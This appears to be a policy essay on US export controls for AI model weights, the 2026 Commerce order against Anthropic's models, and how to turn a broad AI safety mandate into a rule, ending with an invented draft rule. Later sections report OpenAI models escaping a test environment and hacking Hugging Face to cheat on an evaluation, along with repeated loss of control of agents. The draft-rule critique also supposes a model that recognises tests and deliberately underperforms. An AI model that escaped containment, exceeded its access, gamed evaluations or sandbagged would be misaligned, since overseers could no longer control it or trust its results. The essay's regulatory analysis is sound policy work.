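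- **Closed models weaker than the best open one.** The threshold would rise to the number of operations needed to match the most capable published model, judged by a set of widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.
- **Lightly modified open models.** A company could add up to 2×10^25 operations of its own training to a published model, or 25% of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The percentage would become the higher figure once the best open model needed more than 8×10^25.

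Exporting covered weights to any country required a licence, but BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. These companies could hold the weights without applying for a licence, even in a third country, as long as they met security conditions and kept the weights out of Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. For most other recipients, BIS would presume that a licence should be denied.

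The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies trained on advanced chips made with American technology. But it placed no new limits on using a model over the internet, and employees of American and partner-country companies needed no deemed export licence.

### Three models under the rule

The table applies the rule to three imagined American models. Poland is a NATO ally that was not among the 18.

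| Model | Copy on the developer's own servers in Poland | Copy sold to a Polish bank | Polish customers using it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: closed, 1.2×10^26 operations | Allowed, with security measures | Licence needed, denial presumed | No licence needed |
| B: closed, 9×10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| C: published, 2×10^26 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

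Models A and B might perform almost equally well, and C might be better than both. Yet the rule would cover only A, because B is below the threshold and anyone can download C.

Publishing C could also remove the control on A. If matching C takes 2×10^26 operations, the threshold rises to that figure, and A is no longer covered because it falls below the threshold. But if a developer with better methods could match C with 1.1×10^26, A would still be covered, so A's status would depend on whose methods officials assumed.

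If another company trained C further and kept the result private, its version would stay outside the entry as long as the added training used no more than 5×10^25 operations, a quarter of 2×10^26.

A foreign company could raise the threshold in the same way. If a Chinese laboratory published a model as capable as A, the United States would stop controlling A. This was sensible on BIS's reasoning, since the control would no longer keep that capability from China.

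### What the rule solved and what it did not

Training compute gave BIS the measurable quantity that earlier AI entries lacked. Developers plan the number of operations before training starts, so they would usually know by then whether a model would need a licence. BIS left out published models, which avoided a conflict with the exclusion for published information, and exempted most foreign staff, which met one of the main objections from 2019.

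The moving threshold was less precise. BIS relied on the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department to judge which open model was the most powerful, and companies could use that guidance to classify their own models. Benchmarks can rank models differently, so a developer near the threshold might not have known whether its model was above it.

A bigger problem was that efficient training could produce a capable model below the threshold. BIS called the number of operations "a reasonable proxy" for performance, but conceded that companies with better methods got more capability from the same computing. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models. Even if its H800 chips had run at full speed throughout, they would have performed about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The entry would have exempted V3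 anyway because DeepSeek published it, but an American company could have kept an equally efficient model private and exported it freely. The threshold could rise but not fall, although BIS promised to consider better measures.

The rule did little about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. It did not restrict access to covered models over the internet, so a foreign company could have put millions of questions to one and trained a new model on the answers. The new model would probably have fallen below the threshold, because the entry counted the operations used for training but not those used to gather data.

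BIS also had no good way to detect an illegal transfer. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. BIS acknowledged that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, and thieves would ignore the licence requirement. The rule could still have reduced theft by limiting the number of foreign sites that held copies and setting security standards for them, and companies had their own reasons to cooperate.

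### The objections and the replies

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* noted that the administration issued the rule in its final days despite opposition. Most of the criticism was about chips. The rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, largely exempted the 18 partners, and set a quota for every other country not under an arms embargo. The basic quota was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s, though approved data centre companies could buy more.

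The rule divided the European Union by setting chip quotas for Poland, Portugal and Greece but not for Germany and France. The European Commission objected to the restrictions and argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia called the rule misguided and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned that countries with quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers.

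The White House (2025) replied that it wanted to avoid moving a critical technology offshore and to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". BIS pointed to Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries and offered several concessions. A buyer could import about 1,700 H200s a year without a licence, and a government that gave security assurances could have its quota doubled. Some AI companies opposed the rule, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported it and wanted BIS to lower the limit on unlicensed purchases.

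The concessions addressed the complaint about small orders better than the complaint about how countries were ranked. BIS said it had chosen the 18 countries for their safeguards against diversion and because their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Poland and Germany apply the same EU export control regulation, so the first reason did not easily explain why Germany was on the list and Poland was not.

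### Rescission

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The Federal Register (2025) recorded 67 comments on the rule by the close of the comment period, compared with 246 on the much vaguer notice of 2018.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) had advised companies to start preparing, saying that the concerns behind the rule would also motivate Trump administration officials. But on 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The last reason applied much more to the chip quotas than to the control on weights, which seems to have been dropped largely because it was part of the same rule.

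The announcement did not itself change the Export Administration Regulations, so entry 4E091 stayed on the Commerce Control List for another 18 months. BIS's plans for the repeal also changed. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), the bureau sent a replacement to the White House in February 2026, after saying that it intended to rescind only "portions" of the framework.

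In its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, BIS formally repealed the framework, which it wrote had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster confirm that the rule removed 4E091 altogether. The rule kept two parts of the framework, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rules on foreign-made chips, but neither applies to weights. BIS did not replace 4E091 with a new entry, so closed weights presumably went back to EAR99 unless another entry describes them.

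BIS never enforced the control, so there is no evidence about whether it would have worked. No company had to apply for a licence to export weights under it, and no court considered whether weights were "informational materials" that the government may not restrict.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

While 4E091 was still on the list but unenforced, the Commerce Department controlled two AI models through a letter it sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The models were Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a smaller group of users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers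 that day. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

The letter went further than the framework, which had allowed online access and exempted most foreign staff. The letter ended both the access and the exemption. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned customers that they might also have to find internal tools that sent requests to the models automatically. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, described the directive as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

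The order named the two products it covered, but the reason for it was much less clear. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that argument, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right about the danger.

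Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it told Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence to export the models, including for deemed exports. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including one on detecting and addressing security problems. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but at first restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

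BIS has generally treated running software for a remote customer as a service, not an export of the software. If that applies to AI models, the episode left unclear how answering a foreign customer's question exports the model.

### The position in December 2026

No entry on the Commerce Control List now names AI models or their weights, and no general export rule requires a licence to let foreigners use a model online. The November 2026 limits on renting chips to Chinese companies do not stop those companies from using an American model. The ordinary restrictions on embargoed countries and on prohibited users and uses still apply to closed weights. Commerce can also send another letter like the one Anthropic received, and need not consult the public first.

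The main proposals of 2026 would regulate models directly rather than through export law. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for security assessments and ruled out mandatory licences before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills 2026). The letter to Anthropic followed ten days later. In July, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, after what *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia 2026) describes as an autonomous hack by an OpenAI model.

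In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, would make some requirements mandatory, according to Mills. These were among the dozens of AI bills before Congress that Bullis described that month (2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

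A power to block a model's release would avoid some problems of export law, because it would not depend on a user's nationality and could apply to models that developers planned to publish. But Congress or an agency would still have to define an unsafe model. Anthropic objected to the June order but said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

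## Turning a broad AI safety mandate into a rule: the steps in order

If Congress passes one of the bills it was debating in the autumn of 2026, some agency will have a broad mandate and no draft rule, as BIS did in August 2018. The export control record suggests an order for the work. Some of the advice below comes from people who wrote or studied export controls, and the rest is inferred from what happened to a small number of rules.

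### Where the comparison breaks down

An export rule requires a licence to send an item that BIS has named. A safety rule governs conduct, such as how a company tests a model, guards its weights and decides to release it, so someone has to define what counts as good enough. BIS didn't have to do that when it controlled microwave transistors. Its record is therefore much more useful for working out a safety rule's scope, deadlines and upkeep than for working out what a careful developer should do.

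Published software falls outside the EAR, so BIS cannot control a model once its developer posts the weights. Posting the weights of a dangerous model may be the act a safety regulator most needs to regulate, because nobody can take them back. A safety rule also depends somewhat less on allies than an export control does. Foreign sellers could undercut the geospatial control in other countries, but a government can apply a safety rule to anyone who sells in its own market.

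Hirschhorn, Wolf and the other specialists were writing about exports. Even where a lesson is theirs, applying it to AI safety is an inference.

### The eight steps

1. Name the harm. Wolf told Congress's China commission that the biggest problem was the lack of any stated aim beyond weapons. BIS described no danger for its eleven AI items and never drafted an entry for them under Section 1758, but it listed the military uses it feared when it controlled chips. To check this step, officials can take two similar products and each write down which one the rule should cover. If their answers differ, they haven't agreed on the harm.

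2. Choose what to regulate: the model, the developer, the use or the hardware. The record favours hardware, as Flynn and the National Security Commission on AI had advised, but a chip rule does nothing to make a released model safer. A draft is in trouble if it depends on a phrase like "capable of" to connect the thing it regulates to the harm.

3. Find something to measure. This is Hirschhorn's point, and the quantum computing entry of 2024 suggests that it holds even for a technology with no settled use. The best measure is one the company knows before it acts. Training compute has that advantage, but Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that it should only pick out models for closer examination, and Sara Hooker warned the same year that its relation to risk is uncertain and changing. Watch for products that land just under the line, as Nvidia's H20 did, and for law firms that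 read the same words differently.

4. Test the draft against substitutes and open publication. Congress built much of this test into Section 1758, and CSET and Flynn applied it to AI software. The drafter asks whether a person whom the rule stops could get the same thing elsewhere, and what a delay would be worth. The 2025 entry on model weights shows the warning sign, since it could cover a weaker model and leave a stronger published one free.

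5. Set a deadline and name who settles disputes. Section 1758 did neither, and BIS left its AI items undecided for years. That a deadline would have helped is an inference, and a modest one, because BIS was also late with an embargo review that had a deadline. The law should therefore say what happens if the date passes. Repeated slippage is the sign to look for. The law firm Baker Botts thought that a new AI export rule had missed its August 2025 target because of the difficulty of defining "advanced AI" and the length of the review by three departments. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a draft chip rule, and a former official told Freifeld (2026), a Reuters reporter, that this probably reflected differing views inside the administration.

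6. Choose the interim or the full procedure. An interim rule suits cases where advance warning would let people defeat it, as when Chinese buyers could have stocked up on chipmaking equipment. BIS paid for its speed in 2022 with mistakes that outsiders found afterwards. The full procedure suits cases where companies know the products better than the drafter does. BIS took eleven months over its rule on DNA synthesis software and answered the objections. With so few rules to compare, this is only a rough guide. An interim rule has gone wrong if the agency still hasn't answered the comments two years later.

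7. Plan the updates and the expiry. Nvidia had a chip under the first threshold within about a month, and BIS took a year to respond. The geospatial control ended because nobody renewed it, whereas a Section 1758 control would probably continue if nobody acted. Either arrangement can make sense, but the drafter should choose it deliberately (another inference). Dead text is a bad sign: the weights entry stayed on the control list, unenforced, for 18 months.

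8. Pay for enforcement. Wolf called the export agencies overwhelmed, and BIS asked for only five more people to help with its search. An agency is short of staff if companies wait months for a ruling, or if it learns of incidents from the news.

The choice in step 2 affects all the later ones, because each thing a rule can regulate has its own weak point.

| What the rule regulates | Main advantage | Main weakness |
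|---|---|---|
| Model | Developers know the training compute in advance | Efficient training and distillation produce strong models below the line |
| Developer | Revenue figures exist, and few companies qualify | A small company can build or copy a dangerous model |
| Use or customer | The rule aims straight at the harm and need not define AI | Sellers often can't see what customers do, and publishers have no customers to check |
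| Hardware | A few companies make chips and publish their specifications | Buyers can rent computing, and the rule cannot reach a finished model |

### Three mandates outside export control

The table sets out three AI safety mandates against which to test these lessons.

| | US reporting duty | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Executive order of 30 October 2023 | In force 1 August 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 |
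| Trigger | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a very large computing cluster | Basic duties for all such models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Notify BIS each quarter and answer its questions | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
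| Updating | Commerce revises the thresholds | The European Commission can change the threshold or name a model | A state agency sends the legislature recommendations each year |
| State in December 2026 | Order revoked in January 2025, before BIS made its rule final | Duties since August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

#### The US reporting duty

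President Biden's order told Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful models, and gave it 90 days. BIS sent the companies a mandatory survey on the 88th day. The deadline worked here, though a survey of a few companies is much easier to write than a control list entry.

In September 2024, BIS proposed to turn the survey into a regular reporting requirement. The order had defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by what the model could do or could easily learn to do, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. A company can't apply that test to a model it hasn't trained yet, so BIS based the trigger only on numbers. A company would have to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months, or of a cluster that had fast enough connections and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second.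 A cluster that fast would need roughly 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips and, at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

After a notice, BIS would send questions about security, ownership of the weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The vague definition affected only what BIS would ask. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. This design supports the lesson about measurement, and shows how a rule can include a judgement about danger without making companies guess whether it applies to them.

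The 10^26-operation threshold also made the definition of AI almost irrelevant. BIS borrowed a definition from an existing statute that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would include a spam filter, which needs far fewer operations than the threshold. This has had more practical importance since 29 September 2026, when President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the order leaves existing statutes and regulations alone. If Congress enacted a new definition, it could change the scope of rules that depend on the term, but it would hardly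 affect a rule based on a computing threshold.

However, BIS's draft counted operations separately for each run, so a company that trained a model in two runs of 6×10^25 operations each might have owed no notice. The entry for model weights that BIS wrote four months later counted the total across runs.

Good drafting was not enough to get the proposal adopted. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had issued a final rule. BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. The Act remained in force, but BIS no longer had an instruction to use it for this purpose. Section 1758 has no deadline, but it has survived two changes of president since 2018 because only Congress can repeal it. The order's deadline made BIS work quickly, but the slower procedure for issuing a rule may be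 why the rule was unfinished when the order was revoked.

#### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as its capabilities and number of users. The threshold in the American weights entry could only go up, so the European rule handles efficient training better, though it leaves companies near the threshold with some uncertainty.

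Companies above the threshold must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishing the weights exempts a company from some paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk, which is consistent with the difference between safety rules and export rules.

The Act attaches no number to any of these duties and describes systemic risk very loosely. Europe got this rule into force without following the advice to name the harm first, but the Commission named the harms later, in a code of practice published on 10 July 2025. The code lists four dangers for companies to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It came out two months late, about three weeks before the duties applied. The Act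 had allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August. That fallback may have helped, though its effect is hard to separate from the ordinary pressure of a fixed date.

The technical standards went worse. They mainly concern a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. They work by consensus among many experts, which slows them as it does the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Act let the Commission write its own specifications here too, but in November 2025 the Commission instead proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, in some cases to August 2028.

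#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The companies with the heaviest duties must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

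California's law grew out of a policy that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), regulating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, so the law first makes companies produce evidence. BIS sought evidence in 2018 by asking seven questions that nobody had to answer, and much of the response was argument from companies with sales to protect. This suggests that a reporting duty is a better way to learn what a later rule should cover. California's first year supports that inference, partly by showing what the duty missed.

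In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The legislature had named its harms quite precisely, but the law mostly counts an incident only once it has led to death, injury or a catastrophe. That is too late for a law meant to give early warning. Besides naming the harm, a rule should therefore name the event that usually comes before it and require companies to report that event.

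OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, later asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models for break-ins and similar incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). An expert quoted in the article thought such rules could hold back competitors less able to pay for them. A regulator should ask smaller companies about the cost, though OpenAI's interest doesn't make the proposal wrong.

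On 16 November the attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The suit complicates Hirschhorn's view that only precise rules are enforceable, because SB 53's precise list did not cover the hack and the state turned to much vaguer law. But no court has ruled on the claim, and a company cannot learn from a suit filed after the event what it must do in advance.

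SB 53 also requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). BIS could change its chip threshold itself and still needed a year. Critics cited by Brookings worry that companies will stay just under the limits on computing or revenue, and a slow update would let them do so for longer.

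New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that none of California's laws yet sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. The federal executive order of June 2026 doesn't set one either. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the order as encouraging, but not requiring, developers to give the government early access to their models.

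### From one sentence to a draft rule

Suppose a legislature wanted such a standard and passed a single sentence: "Developers must not release dangerous AI models without adequate safeguards." "Dangerous", "release" and "adequate" are as open to interpretation as "emerging" was in 2018. The draft below is an invented example that follows the eight steps.

The regulator first names two harms: a model helping untrained people make biological weapons, and a model breaking into computer systems by itself. The regulator then writes five clauses.

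1. Definition. A dangerous model is one that, with its safeguards switched off, scores above a published mark on either of two tests. The weapons test measures how much the model improves untrained people's results on harmless tasks that stand in for making a weapon. The hacking test measures how often the model breaks into up-to-date systems without human help.
2. Trigger. A developer must run both tests on any model that it trains with more than 10^26 operations, counting all later training. The regulator may order tests on a smaller model if it gives written reasons.
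3. Duty. A developer must not release a dangerous model until outside testers have spent 500 hours trying to get past its safeguards and have failed. "Release" means letting anyone outside the company use the model or obtain its weights.
4. Deadline. The developer sends the results to the regulator 30 days before release, and may go ahead if the regulator has not objected in writing by then. If government departments disagree about an objection, the national security adviser decides within the same 30 days.
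5. Update and expiry. Every January the regulator revises the marks and the number of operations, or publishes its reasons for leaving them alone. The rule ends after five years unless the legislature renews it.

The filing duty could take effect at once as an interim rule, because developers given six months' warning might rush releases. The tests should go through public comment first, since companies and outside researchers know more than the regulator about measuring models. A fee on each filing would pay for staff.

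A company that trains a model with 1.5×10^26 operations and then adds 10^25 more has used 1.6×10^26 in total, so it runs the tests. If the model scores above the threshold only on hacking, ten outside testers spend a little over a week attacking its safeguards against that use. With the 30-day wait, the rule delays release by about forty days. By comparison, the federal order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days of voluntary early access. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm.

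### Attacking the draft

The trigger is the easiest part of the rule to get around. A company with efficient methods, or one that trains on a stronger model's answers, could build a dangerous model with a tenth of the operations that trigger the rule. The regulator could order tests on the model only if it knew the model existed, and the draft doesn't require anyone to report it. Requiring a short notice at 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, would alert the regulator to many of these models with little burden, but it would still miss small models trained on the answers of larger ones.

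Developers could also build models to score just below a published mark, as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below a published chip threshold. The regulator can make this harder by publishing its method but keeping the actual tasks secret. Switching off the safeguards stops a model from scoring low by refusing, but no wording of the rule can rule out a model that recognises the test and does worse than it could.

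Five hundred hours of failed attacks is a weak standard for "adequate". If 100,000 people use the model for one minute each on its first day, they will have spent about 1,700 hours on it, and someone will probably find a way through. The draft should also require developers to report such discoveries and fix them by a set date, and it should say that a developer who does so has not broken the rule. Otherwise any workaround could be grounds for stopping a release, which was Anthropic's objection to Commerce's order of June 2026. The 500-hour threshold is arbitrary, but a company can at least show that it met it.

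The draft would not cover the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. The mandate itself covers only release, and the regulator can't fix that by stretching a definition without risking a lawsuit. It would have to ask the legislature to add a second duty, to contain models during training and testing. That duty would need its own trigger, because a company can't know a model's test scores before training it.

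The draft also implicitly bans publishing the weights of dangerous models. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove the safeguards, so a dangerous model with published weights could never pass the outside tests. The drafter should state this ban explicitly and expect a legal challenge, because American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech.

A foreign laboratory might then publish an equally capable model. BIS's weights entry raised its threshold to match in that case, which made sense for an export control. A safety rule with the same clause would release every developer from its requirements as soon as one reckless laboratory published such a model. Letting the regulator grant exemptions model by model would be better, though the regulator would face heavy pressure to grant them.

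Clause 4 treats the regulator's silence as permission, so an understaffed regulator would let every model through, much as every AI item got through under Section 1758 while the departments deliberated. If silence counted as refusal, a staff shortage would halt releases, and the rule would amount to the licensing that the June 2026 order ruled out. A middle course is to require the regulator to issue a written decision with reasons on every filing and to publish how many filings it missed. This would not stop a bad release, but the public would know that nobody had checked it.

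The draft lets the national security adviser break ties, which Section 1758 gave no one the power to do, but the outcome then depends on who holds the office. The power to revise the thresholds each January also depends on who is in office. An administration that wanted no limits could raise the thresholds until no model counted as dangerous. BIS loosened controls in a similar way in January 2026, when it eased its review of H200 sales to China without changing its definition of an advanced chip. Writing the thresholds into the statute would prevent this, but then only the legislature could correct them when a new training method made them useless.
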